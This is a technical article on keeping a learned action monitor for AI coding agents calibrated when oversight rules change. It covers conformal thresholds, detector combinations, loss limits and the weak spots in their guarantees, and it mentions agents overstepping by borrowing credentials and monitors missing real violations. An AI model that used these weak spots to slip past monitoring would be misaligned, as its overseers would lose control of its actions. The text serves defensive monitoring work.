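# Which Learned Monitor Statistics Stay Valid After the Oversight Rules Change

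## What an action monitor learns, and what a rule change can alter

An action monitor scores an AI agent's actions and decides whether to allow each one, send it to a person for review, or block it. The agents are language models that use tools to run shell commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. People often miss dangerous actions in this sort of work. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one permission prompt partway through each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

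A monitor can run on fixed settings or learn as it operates. If it learns, it may store past tasks and their scores, a threshold that it adjusts with experience, weights on its components, and a record for each agent. The rules may then change, for example because the security team wants fewer interruptions or the legal department decides that a certain kind of upload now counts as a violation. The rule change leaves the stored values as they were, and the monitor keeps using them unless someone intervenes. Whether each value still means the same thing depends on the information used to compute it.

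### One task, from tool call to label

Suppose a company uses coding agents to fix bugs and run builds. Its monitor has three detectors. Each gives an action a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Detector A scores actions for destructive commands, B for data leaving the company, and C for the use of credentials that the task did not call for.

An agent is repairing a failing build. Halfway through, it opens another project's configuration file, takes an access token from it, and uploads a log to an address outside the repository. Detector A gives that action 0.20, B gives it 0.90 and C gives it 0.85. The monitor takes the plain average of the three scores, 0.65. It does the same for every other action and uses the highest average as the task's score. The threshold is 0.62, so the monitor flags the task and holds it. A reviewer reads the transcript and finds that the token was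 a shared test token and the address belonged to the company's own log service. The reviewer marks the task harmless, and that label goes back into the monitor.

Working monitors have the same outline but more parts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in two stages. A fast filter, set to lean toward blocking, gives a yes or a no, and only the actions it flags go on to a slower pass with written reasoning. OpenAI's internal monitoring has several layers, which its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Fixed rules can also determine the final decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya,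 2026) sorts each proposed action into allow, review or deny. A matching prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that matches no rule goes to review.

The example counts alarms per task, but alarms can also be counted per action or per group of retries. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and a harmless task gives it ten independent chances to do so, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same scores and threshold therefore give a false-alarm rate of 5% per action and about 40% per task.

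Labels can be unreliable too. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) allows labels to come from an answer key, from running code or from a human reviewer. A person often has to judge agent work, and a user clicking "approve" doesn't judge it the way a careful reviewer does. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A company that labeled every approved action "harmless" would include violations in its harmless records, and because violations tend to score high, its threshold would rise.

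### What the monitor stores

The verdict on the build task can touch four stored statistics.

The *calibration set* is a collection of past tasks with known labels, whose scores set the threshold. The company's set has 199 tasks, all harmless, which reviewers found by checking a random sample of finished tasks. The company keeps only harmless tasks because it wants to control the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tasks that the monitor flags. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does the same for phishing filters, with 2,000 confirmed-legitimate emails. The build task should not join the 199, even though it is harmless and has a label. It reached a reviewer because it scored high, and a set full of such tasks would put the threshold too high.

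A *running threshold* is a single number that moves slightly after each outcome to keep the error rate near its target as the traffic changes. In the company's monitor, it starts at the calibrated value of 0.62, and a false alarm like this one raises it slightly. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a closely similar monitor in robotics, which watches a robot's control policy and raises an alarm once the episode's highest risk score passes the threshold. After the episode, the monitor receives the outcome and moves the threshold only if the robot succeeded.

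*Expert weights* set how much each detector counts toward the combined score, and the monitor updates them according to how well each detector has done. The company started with a third each, which is why the combined score was a plain average. Detectors B and C both scored the harmless build task high and A scored it low, so some weight shifts toward A. The last linear layer of the robot monitor's network is similar, though not identical. The robot monitor refits that layer after every episode while pulling the result back toward the original values, and everything beneath it stays frozen. Changing the expert weights also changes the combined score of every task, including the 199 on file, so the live monitor uses a frozen copy of the weights, and the company swaps in the updated ones only when it recalibrates.

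The last of the four is the *per-agent profile*, which records how often the monitor has flagged an agent, how reviewers ruled, and what the agent's usual scores are. The monitor uses these statistics to judge the agent's next action. The build agent's profile gains one flag and one clearance. Claude Code keeps a simpler version, a count of blocks in the current session, and a human takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

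### How 199 ranks become a threshold

The 0.62 came from split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from ranked calibration scores and has an error guarantee that assumes no particular distribution. "Split" means that the calibration data are separate from the data used to train the detectors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the version that suits a monitor under the heading of outlier detection.

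It is short. Freeze the detectors and the way they combine. Score *n* harmless tasks and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Choose the false-alarm rate you can live with and call it α. Then take the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up", and flag any new task that scores above it. The company has n = 199 and α = 0.05, so k = 200 × 0.95 = 190. Its threshold is the 190th smallest of the 199 scores, with nine scores above it.

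This works because a new harmless task of the same kind as the 199 old ones is equally likely to take any place when all 200 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Leaving ties aside, each place has a chance of 1 in 200. The monitor flags the task only when its score is above the 190th smallest old score, which puts it between 191st and 200th place. There are ten such places, so the chance of a flag is 10 in 200, or 5%. For any *n* old scores, the same count gives a chance of (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and the rounding up in the formula for *k* keeps that at α or less.

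The argument does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other model, or that the detectors are any good. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with scores that are pure noise, where the guarantee still holds but the output is useless. A monitor made of random numbers would flag 5% of the company's harmless tasks and also about 5% of its violations. The guarantee limits only false alarms, not the miss rate, which is the share of violations that the monitor does not flag.

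Tied scores make the count of places inexact, but the false-alarm limit still holds because the monitor flags fewer harmless tasks than the target allows, sometimes far fewer. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate emails for phishing and got only ten distinct scores across the whole corpus. At a 1% target, the conformal threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but caught only 56.4% of the phishing emails. An ordinary tuned threshold caught 88.7% but exceeded the target, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Although the conformal threshold was valid, they judged it too conservative to deploy.

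The size of the calibration set also matters. With 18 harmless tasks and a 5% target, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor flags nothing. Stricter actions, such as automatic blocking, need more data. Bista and colleagues convert each new score to a p-value: count the calibration scores at least as high as the new one, add one, and divide by n + 1. They clear anything above 0.10, send lower values to an analyst and then to a specialist, and block automatically at 0.005 or below. With 199 calibration tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, so the company could automatically block a task only if it scored higher than every harmless task in the set.

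The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. For the set it drew, the long-run rate will be somewhat higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points if the tasks are independent and the scores have no ties. Gao sets a stricter requirement: 95% confidence that the chosen threshold's false-alarm rate stays within the budget. With a 5% budget, no finite threshold can meet this requirement unless there are at least 59 independent harmless units. For the company's 199 tasks, Gao's rule raises the threshold from the 190th smallest score to the 195th, so the monitor will miss more violations.

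Everything above relied on the phrase "the same kind of thing". The exact condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the data is the same in any order. If the 200 tasks were shuffled, nobody could pick out the new one better than by chance. Independent draws from one fixed population meet the condition, and so do some dependent data. The tasks can range from typo fixes to complicated database migrations, as long as new work comes from the same mix.

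Exchangeability often holds only approximately. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, applies a conformal threshold to robots, calibrating on successful runs of familiar tasks and then monitoring unfamiliar ones. Bista and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate in such cases is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between old and new harmless traffic, meaning the largest difference between the two in the probability of any one event. The company isn't given ε in practice, but a shift of ten percentage points could raise its false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%.

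The other condition is that the scoring stays fixed. Whenever the scorer changes, Bista and colleagues freeze the new version, collect and score fresh harmless examples, and recompute the ranks before deploying it.

### Four ways to revise the rules

A rule revision is a deliberate change to the monitor's threshold, its way of combining detectors, its definition of a violation, or what happens after a flag. Because the change is deliberate, a company that revises its own rules has the date, the old wording and the new wording, and can work out in advance which stored numbers the change will affect. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, by contrast, has to adapt without information about when or how its conditions change.

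The smallest revision changes the threshold, or the target rate used to set it. For example, the company decides that a 5% interruption rate is too high and asks for 2%. Every task keeps its score and label.

A new combination of the same detectors goes deeper. If the company replaces the average with the maximum, the build task's score jumps from 0.65 to 0.90, though the detectors' own outputs have not moved. Claude Code's two stages show how much can ride on this. When Anthropic tested the fast filter alone, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When a block required both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The set of real cases held only 52 actions, so the miss rates are rough.)

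The company can also redefine what counts as a violation. In Claude Code, this definition is editable text that specifies which domains and repositories to trust, which of more than twenty kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to make. In 2026 Anthropic added explicit rules on where secrets and confidential information may go, and a check for whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. An upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another. If the company had banned borrowing tokens across projects, its reviewer would have marked the build task as a violation, but the detector outputs would have been the same.

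Finally, the company can change what happens after a flag, or which tasks its reviewers see. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent normally receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path, and continues working. For some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, Anthropic has since added hard denies, which the monitor should never approve; a user who wants the action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such changes affect what agents do next and which new labels reviewers return, but not existing scores or labels.

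Real releases mix these kinds of change. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code monitor on Anthropic's behalf, and Anthropic responded by adding the new data rules and giving the classifier more context, such as the state of the repository. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. When a release changes both the definition of a violation and the scorer, as this one did, it helps to separate the changes before checking whether any stored statistic is still valid. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues give each set of rules a version, log every decision with the version that produced it, and rerun old cases under a candidate version to list those it would newly allow, review or deny. This list shows how the new rules affect decisions, but the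 stored statistics have to be checked separately.

### The dependency test

To check a statistic, we list the quantities that went into it and ask whether the revision *redefines* or *redistributes* each one.

A revision redefines a quantity when the same logged task would now give a different value. Switching from the average to the maximum redefines the combined score, and banning borrowed tokens redefines some labels. A revision redistributes a quantity when each task keeps its value but the mix of tasks that arrive or get recorded changes. Replay, recomputing a statistic under the new rules from logged scores, actions and labels, can fix a redefinition if the log holds enough detail. Replay alone cannot fix a redistribution, because the log is a sample of the old traffic. Fixing a redistribution takes new data or an assumption about how the old traffic relates to the new. If a revision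 neither redefines nor redistributes anything on the list, the statistic carries over unchanged.

Gao sets a similar requirement for claims about a monitor's alarms. Each claim applies to a particular target, alarm unit, calibration population and cost, among other things, and anyone who changes one of these must argue that the result still holds. The dependency test applies this requirement to each stored statistic separately, since one revision can invalidate one statistic without affecting another.

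| Statistic | What it stores | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | Scores of 199 harmless tasks | Detector outputs, combination rule, alarm unit, labels, choice of which tasks to review |
| Running threshold | One number | Combined scores, labels, target rate, the order in which tasks arrived |
| Expert weights | One weight per detector | Detector outputs, labels, the measure of a detector's success, choice of which tasks to review |
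| Per-agent profile | Counts and averages for one agent | The agent's actions, the detectors' scores, past flags (and so past thresholds), labels, what followed each flag |

Suppose the company has until now stopped a task at the first flag, but from Monday the agent may try another route and continue, as in Claude Code. The detectors, the combination rule and the definition of a violation stay the same, so all 199 scores on file are still correct. But tasks that used to end at a flag now continue through a second attempt and perhaps a third. Because a task's score is the highest of all its actions' scores, more actions mean more chances of a high score. Harmless tasks will tend to score higher than the 199 did, and the monitor will flag more than 5% of them at the old threshold. Rescoring the old tasks can't show this, because the extra attempts never happened. The revision also affects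 the profiles, since an agent that now makes three attempts instead of one can collect more flags per task with no change in how it behaves on any single attempt.

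## Calibration sets when the threshold or the combination of rules changes

Suppose the company's security team lowers the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%. Nothing in the calibration set's row of the dependency table has changed, so all 199 stored scores are still correct. The threshold of 0.62 is out of date because it was calculated for the 5% target.

### Reading a new threshold from old scores

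The company can replace the threshold without reviewing or rescoring anything. The rank formula from Angelopoulos and Bates now gives 200 × 0.98 = 196, so the company sorts the same 199 scores and takes the 196th smallest instead of the 190th. A 1% target uses the 198th score, and a 0.5% target uses the 199th, which is the highest. Below 0.5% there is no finite threshold, because a target of α needs at least 1/α − 1 harmless tasks.

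That is enough for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. Gao's stricter requirement, 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen, needs more. The most cautious finite threshold is the highest calibration score. It is still too low if all *m* harmless scores happened to miss the top α of harmless traffic, and for independent tasks the chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. If the company will accept a chance δ of being wrong, it needs

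m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 0.05 this gives 58.4, which is where the minimum of 59 tasks comes from.

| Target false-alarm rate | Threshold from 199 scores, average guarantee | Fewest tasks for any threshold | Threshold from 199 scores, 95% confidence | Fewest independent tasks for any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190th smallest | 19 | 195th smallest | 59 |
| 2% | 196th smallest | 49 | 199th smallest | 149 |
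| 1% | 198th smallest | 99 | none | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199th smallest | 199 | none | 598 |
| 0.1% | none | 999 | none | 2,995 |

The company can therefore meet its 2% target with confidence only by setting the threshold at the highest harmless score it has recorded, which means missing more violations. With more data, it could lower the threshold. In Gao's tests with a 5% target, the threshold had to be the highest score on a benchmark with 69 harmless calibration units, but could be the 12th highest on one with 372. A third benchmark, built from web tasks, had only 23 independent units. Even a 10% target needs 29, so Gao's monitor abstained. Gao doesn't count the absence of false alarms there as a success, because the monitor raised no alarms at all. The confidence calculation also requires independent tasks, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

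Sometimes a revision sets the threshold directly, as when a company adopts the 0.70 that another office already uses for the same monitor. The stored scores can then be used to estimate the flag rate. If 3 of the 199 exceed 0.70, the estimate is 1.5%, but such an estimate is about as likely to be too low as not. Mouzouni found a similar problem in estimating the share of questions on which an AI system's most frequent answer is acceptable. The estimate taken directly from the calibration scores was too high for 40–47% of calibration sets. Mouzouni's remedy is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the most pessimistic rate compatible with the count at a chosen confidence level. For 3 flags in 199 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound is about 3.9%.

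All this assumes that the company stored its scores at full precision. An early version of *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns when a language-model agent is about to fail its task, compared scores as 32-bit numbers. These were too coarse to represent the tiny step between the threshold and the calibration scores tied with it, so tied runs set off alarms and raised the false-alarm rate in several tests. With 64-bit comparison and a 10% false-alarm target, 25 of 48 test runs never raised an alert. The risk scores had only a few levels, and successful calibration runs reached the highest level so often that every permissible threshold lay above it, a problem that rereading the scores at a new target can't fix.

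### Choosing the target after seeing the scores

The security team's 2% target came from outside the calibration set. Suppose instead that an engineer looks at the sorted scores, sees that they rise gradually up to the 198th and then jump at the 199th, and sets the threshold at the 198th score. The engineer then records the target that matches this threshold, which is 1%.

The jump could be a real feature of harmless work, or the 199 tasks could by chance have missed a range where harmless tasks do sometimes score. Choosing the widest gap makes it more likely that the gap is due to chance. Suppose harmless scores are independent and spread evenly over their range. An average gap between neighboring scores then contains 1/200 of harmless traffic, but the widest of the nine gaps among the top ten scores contains about 2.8 times as much. If the engineer always sets the threshold at the bottom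 of the widest of those nine, and it lies just above the 198th score, the true false-alarm rate averages 1.9%, nearly double the nominal 1%.

The rank argument counts the places above a position *k*, and it fails here because *k* was not fixed before the scores came in. When *k* depends on the scores, a new task is no longer equally likely to fall in any place relative to it. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes the same problem, which it calls selection bias, when an analyst asks for 95% coverage, finds the predictions too vague to use, and lowers the coverage to 80%.

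A new target of 2% is safe if the company chose it because it has two reviewers, but less safe than it looks if the company chose it because the 5% threshold was producing too many alarms. This is true even if nobody looked at the calibration scores, because the number of alarms depends on the threshold, which depends on those scores. A company whose calibration scores happened to be low is more likely to see too many alarms and tighten its target, and its new threshold will come from the same low scores.

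### Restoring the guarantee

One repair is to pay for all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the share of calibration scores above a threshold can be from the true share of harmless tasks above it, simultaneously for every threshold. In the form that Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use, the allowance at confidence 1 − δ is

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, the allowance is 9.6 percentage points for 199 independent tasks and 3.0 points for 2,000. The engineer who set the threshold at the 198th score can therefore claim only that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%, and no finite threshold would support a claim of 5%. With 2,000 tasks a 5% claim is possible, but the threshold may leave at most 39 scores above it, compared with 99 under the ordinary rule. The allowance is this large because it has the same width at every rate, although the uncertainty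 about a rate near 5% is much smaller than about a rate near 50%. With this allowance, the company may look at the scores as long as it likes and pick any threshold.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) has the user list candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, the user tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit, and keeps the candidate only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The simplest version divides the permitted chance of wrongly keeping a candidate equally among the candidates. The user may then choose any candidate that was kept, for any reason, including its performance on the same data.

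Suppose the company had declared five thresholds from 0.60 to 0.80 and wanted 95% confidence in a 5% limit. Each candidate gets a 1% chance of error. A candidate passes if it flags three or fewer of the 199 harmless tasks, because a monitor with a true rate of 5% would flag that few less than 1% of the time. The allowance would be four flags with a single candidate and two with twenty, so the list lowers it very little compared with the band for all thresholds. The company has to write the list before it scores the calibration tasks, so it can't use this method if it has already seen the 199 scores.

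For a quantity like the false-alarm rate, the company can avoid even that small penalty by testing the candidates in a fixed order, from the highest threshold down. Each test gets the full 5% chance of error, and the company stops at the first failure. It certifies a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Candidates after that one add no risk, because the company tests them only if that mistake has already occurred.

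A robotics study, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), applies tests of this kind to two limits at once, one on alarms during successful episodes and one on failures where the alarm comes too late or never. Of the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with the most early detections, and if none pass, it abstains. The company couldn't do this with its 199 harmless tasks alone, because testing a limit on missed violations requires a set of labeled violations.

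The remaining repair is to set the threshold on fresh data. The engineer may use the old scores to choose any target, provided that the threshold then comes from harmless tasks that played no part in the choice. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a method for question-answering systems, fixes the new configuration, the sample size and the threshold rule before drawing the calibration block. Splitting the existing set would also work, but it would leave only about 100 of the 199 scores for setting the threshold, too few for an average target below roughly 1%. With either approach, a target that gave a convenient number of alarms on the old scores may give a slightly different number on the new ones.

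### Limits on something other than the false-alarm rate

A revision can also change the quantity that the company wants to limit. Suppose false alarms on long tasks have become the main problem, because a reviewer may need half an hour to read one transcript and two minutes to read another. The company drops its 5% target and instead requires that false alarms take up no more than half a minute of reviewer time per harmless task on average.

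Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the ranking method to limits like this. Each task has a *loss* that depends on the threshold. Here it is zero if the monitor doesn't flag the task, and the review time in minutes if it does. The loss must have a known maximum *B*, and it must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious about the error in question. Raising the threshold can only remove false alarms, so wasted minutes qualify. The rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

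(total loss on the n calibration tasks + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 tasks, a maximum of 30 minutes and a target of 0.5 minutes per task, the total loss must be at most 200 × 0.5 − 30 = 70 minutes. The company lowers the threshold as far as it can while keeping the total review time for harmless tasks above it within 70 minutes. This requires the old scores and the length of each review, but no new labels. If every false alarm has a loss of 1, the rule allows nine false alarms at a 5% target, which again puts the threshold at the 190th score.

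The 30 minutes stand in for the loss on the next task, which nobody knows yet. If the company did know it, it could set the threshold using all 200 losses. By exchangeability, the next task's expected loss at that threshold would be the average of the 200, which is at most α. The actual rule uses the worst case, 30 minutes, for the missing loss, so its threshold is at least as high. Since the loss never increases with the threshold, the expected loss can't be higher either. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on medical images, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a model missed. With a 10% limit and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.9%.

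Some sensible limits violate the monotonicity condition. For example, reviewers might ask that at most half of the flags they see turn out to be harmless. Raising the threshold can remove harmless tasks and violations in any proportion, so the share of harmless flags can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This is valid, but useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

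*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, which is measured by how much the loss on a task changes, on average, when that task is left out of the data used to pick the threshold. If this change is at most β, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most β. For a limit on the share of bad flags, β depends on how many places the chosen threshold can move in the ranking when one task is removed. With 199 labeled tasks and a limit of one half, each place adds half a percentage point to β. The company can estimate the number of places by resampling its data. The number is small for a detector that ranks tasks well.

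The possible excess over the target is much larger for an arbitrary bounded loss. Angelopoulos's general bound on this excess, which assumes independent tasks and one setting with no loss, is about 15 percentage points for 199 tasks and a grid of 21 thresholds, and 5 points for 2,000 tasks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess for finite samples. At the company's size, it is often better to test a short list of declared candidates with *Learn then Test*, which does not require a monotone loss.

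### New rules from the same detectors

Now suppose the company changes how the detectors combine. It has been flagging a task when detector A (destructive commands) or detector B (data leaving the company) gives a high score. Too many of the flags are ordinary log exports, so the new rule flags a task only when A and C (unneeded credentials) both give high scores on the same action.

Combining two detector scores with "or" takes the higher score, and combining them with "and" takes the lower, because both scores are above a threshold exactly when the lower one is. The task's score is still the highest score among its actions. Here are three harmless tasks with two actions each, with detector scores listed in the order A, B, C.

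| Harmless task | First action | Second action | "A or B" | "A and C", same action | "A and C", anywhere in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log export | 0.10, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Database cleanup | 0.75, 0.05, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Dependency upgrade | 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The log export drops from the highest score to the middle, and the database cleanup now scores highest. The revision redefines every combined score, so the old ranks no longer apply. Because the detector outputs haven't changed, the company can use them to recompute the score for all 199 tasks. It then sorts the new scores and takes the 190th as the threshold, and the usual guarantee applies.

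The last two columns show why it matters how the company stored those outputs. If it had kept only each detector's highest score per task, it would have 0.70 for A and 0.60 for C on the dependency upgrade, and couldn't tell that they came from different actions. It could calibrate the rule "A and C anywhere in the task", but that isn't the rule it adopted. "Or" doesn't have this problem, because the highest score in the task is the highest of the detectors' highest scores.

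The company can do less if the log holds only the final decisions. It would then know only that nine of the 199 harmless tasks scored above the old threshold. The lower of A and C can't exceed A, and A can't exceed the higher of A and B, so no task scores higher under the new rule than under the old one. The old threshold therefore still keeps false alarms at or below 5%. The rate may fall much further, to 0.5% for example, and the monitor would then detect fewer violations. Without scores, the company can't find out how far it could lower the threshold without exceeding 5%. If the rule had instead changed from "A and C" to "A or B", scores could only have stayed the same or risen, and the old threshold would no longer have guaranteed any limit on false alarms.

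If the company recomputes a dozen combinations and keeps the one that looks best on the 199 tasks, the selection problem returns, because it has again chosen after seeing the data. To avoid this, it can declare each pairing of a rule and a threshold as a candidate in advance. With three rules and five thresholds there are 15 candidates, and each may flag at most two of the 199 tasks for the company to have 95% confidence in a 5% limit.

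*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for such changes. One classifier is trained to recognize 23 elements of a language model's behavior from its internal activations, such as "making a threat" or "payment tools". Users combine these elements into rules with "and", "or" and "not", and can change a rule without retraining anything. For example, the phishing rule fires when the model is creating content that involves personal data, a request for information or a request to click something.

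But reusing detectors under new rules doesn't guarantee the same error rates. Rozenfeld and colleagues set a separate threshold for each element, using held-out misuse conversations and 20 checked dialogues per element, then apply the rules to the resulting yes-or-no answers. A rule's false-alarm rate depends on how often its elements appear together in harmless conversations, which separate thresholds don't control. On two public collections of ordinary conversation, the system's false-alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. A company with a 5% false-alarm target would need to calibrate each rule as a whole, using the company's own traffic.

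If the company adds a new detector, D, for background processes that outlive their task, it can't calibrate D with the stored outputs of A, B and C. It has to run D on the 199 old tasks, which it can do only if it kept whatever D reads, whether that is the commands, the state of the repository or the model's activations. The company must also not have trained D on those tasks. In a design like GAVEL's, one classifier scores all the elements, so retraining it to add another may shift the scores of the old ones, and the company would then have to rescore the old tasks on every element.

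*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in robots. A monitor that recognizes a gripper "holding" an object may need a new perception module before anyone can write a rule about "dropping" it. The paper's method avoids training one by measuring the distance between an existing vision model's outputs for camera images and its outputs for reference images. Each new concept still needs its own reference images and a calibrated distance threshold.

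### One calibration for every "and" and "or" rule

Recomputing the threshold for each new rule takes little work if the company has cached the right scores. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) instead calibrate once for a whole family of rules, including those nobody has written yet.

Their monitors watch robots and cars through images. The safety rules concern physical quantities, such as the clearance in front of a vehicle, which the monitor must estimate because it can't measure them. The family starts from a fixed dictionary of basic conditions, each tied to a time window, such as "front clearance stayed safe over the last 4 steps" or "the robot reached its goal within the last 16". Every condition has a margin, which is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails.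 A higher margin means safer, the reverse of the scores from the company's detectors. Users can combine conditions as many times as they like with "and", which takes the lower margin, and "or", which takes the higher.

Calibration uses the errors in the estimated margins. For each calibration episode, the method computes how much the monitor overestimated each margin in the dictionary, divides each overestimate by a scale for that condition, and keeps the largest result. The allowance is the value at the usual conformal rank among these results. In a new episode, the method multiplies the allowance by each condition's scale and subtracts it from that condition's estimated margin. The resulting lower bounds are all correct together with at least 90% probability.

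The step from conditions to rules uses two properties of "lower of" and "higher of". Both are *monotone*, meaning that reducing an input never raises the output. So if every estimated margin is at or below the true one, the estimated margin of any rule built from them is also at or below its true margin. The bounds for all rules therefore hold whenever all the dictionary's bounds hold, and there is no need to divide the error among rules. Both are also *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no input is wrong by more than some amount, the output isn't either, so long rules don't accumulate error. Hoxha and colleagues also prove that a monitor must estimate at least the dictionary's margins to support every rule in this way, because each basic condition is itself a rule.

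They tested two designs. The *dictionary* monitor directly estimates the margins of the conditions, including their time windows. The *rolling* monitor estimates only the current values, which is easier to learn, and builds the windows from its recent estimates. The baseline also works from individual values, but it uses a union bound, which divides the permitted 10% error among all the quantities and time steps a rule involves.

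The first test simulated a crossroad where a robot passes three pedestrians while the monitor receives small overhead images degraded by fog, compression and noise. Seven basic quantities and five time windows gave a dictionary of 70 conditions. The test used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The second test used 8.8-second scenes of real driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, redrawn as overhead views, with 50,000 scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. The table shows the allowance each method subtracted, so smaller is better.

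| Rule | Union-bound baseline | Rolling monitor | Dictionary monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad: front safe, 1 step | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Crossroad: front safe, 4 steps | 3.76 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Crossroad: front safe, 16 steps | 6.68 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Crossroad: front and left safe, 4 steps | 5.62 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Waymo: front safe, 1 step | 2.01 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Waymo: front safe, 4 steps | 3.00 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
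| Waymo: front safe, 16 steps | 5.49 | 2.94 | 1.91 |
| Waymo: front, left and right safe, 4 steps | 5.80 | 2.29 | 1.59 |

The baseline's allowance is 2.5 to 12 times the dictionary monitor's, which affects how often each can certify safety. The 16-step crossroad rule was satisfied throughout, but the dictionary monitor could certify safety 87% of the time and the baseline 36%.

These figures don't show how large an allowance must be to cover all the rules at once, because Hoxha and colleagues calculated each allowance for one rule, using only the errors in the conditions it mentions. An allowance that covers the entire family is at least as large, and usually larger. The researchers had cached the calibration errors, so a new rule needed a new ranking but no new data or model runs.

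The table also describes a guarantee that holds at one randomly chosen moment in an episode. A monitor that counts alarms per task needs something closer to the stronger version, which holds at every moment of the episode. For the 4-step crossroad rule, the stronger version raises the dictionary monitor's allowance from 0.39 to 5.82 and lowers the share of time it can certify as safe from 97% to 50%.

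A monitor can also meet a 90% guarantee overall but fall short of 90% in the cases that matter most. In the Waymo test, one safety-critical condition held 96% of the time. The dictionary monitor met its overall guarantee on that condition but certified as safe 32% of the moments when the condition was violated. These errors hardly affected the average because violations were so rare.

The company can use the same monotonicity argument. Any rule that combines A, B and C with "and" and "or" has a score no higher than the highest of the three. So the company calibrates the broadest rule, "A or B or C", and sets the threshold at the 190th of those 199 scores. At that threshold, every other "and" and "or" rule over the same detectors also flags at most 5% of harmless tasks, even one that an engineer picks after studying the data. A narrow rule such as "A and C" will usually flag far fewer and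 miss violations that a threshold calibrated for that rule would have caught, so this works best as a temporary setting after a rule changes, until someone recalibrates.

The same limits apply here. The dictionary is fixed, so adding a condition requires training the monitor to estimate it and calibrating again. The calibration episodes and the new episode must be exchangeable. Hoxha and colleagues could also check their estimates against true positions and speeds, whereas a company watching coding agents has a reviewer's verdict on each task and no true value for "suspiciousness". Finally, the rules can't contain "not", although GAVEL's rule language permits it. A low score from C makes "not C" true, so a rule like "A or not C" could flag nearly every harmless task while all three detectors stayed below the threshold. GAVEL's graded score for "and" fails for a different reason: it is the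 geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, which is monotone but not 1-Lipschitz. If one element is certain, moving the other from 0 to 0.01 raises the rule's score from 0 to 0.1, so a small error in one detector can become ten times larger in the rule's score.

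## Calibration sets when the definition of a violation changes

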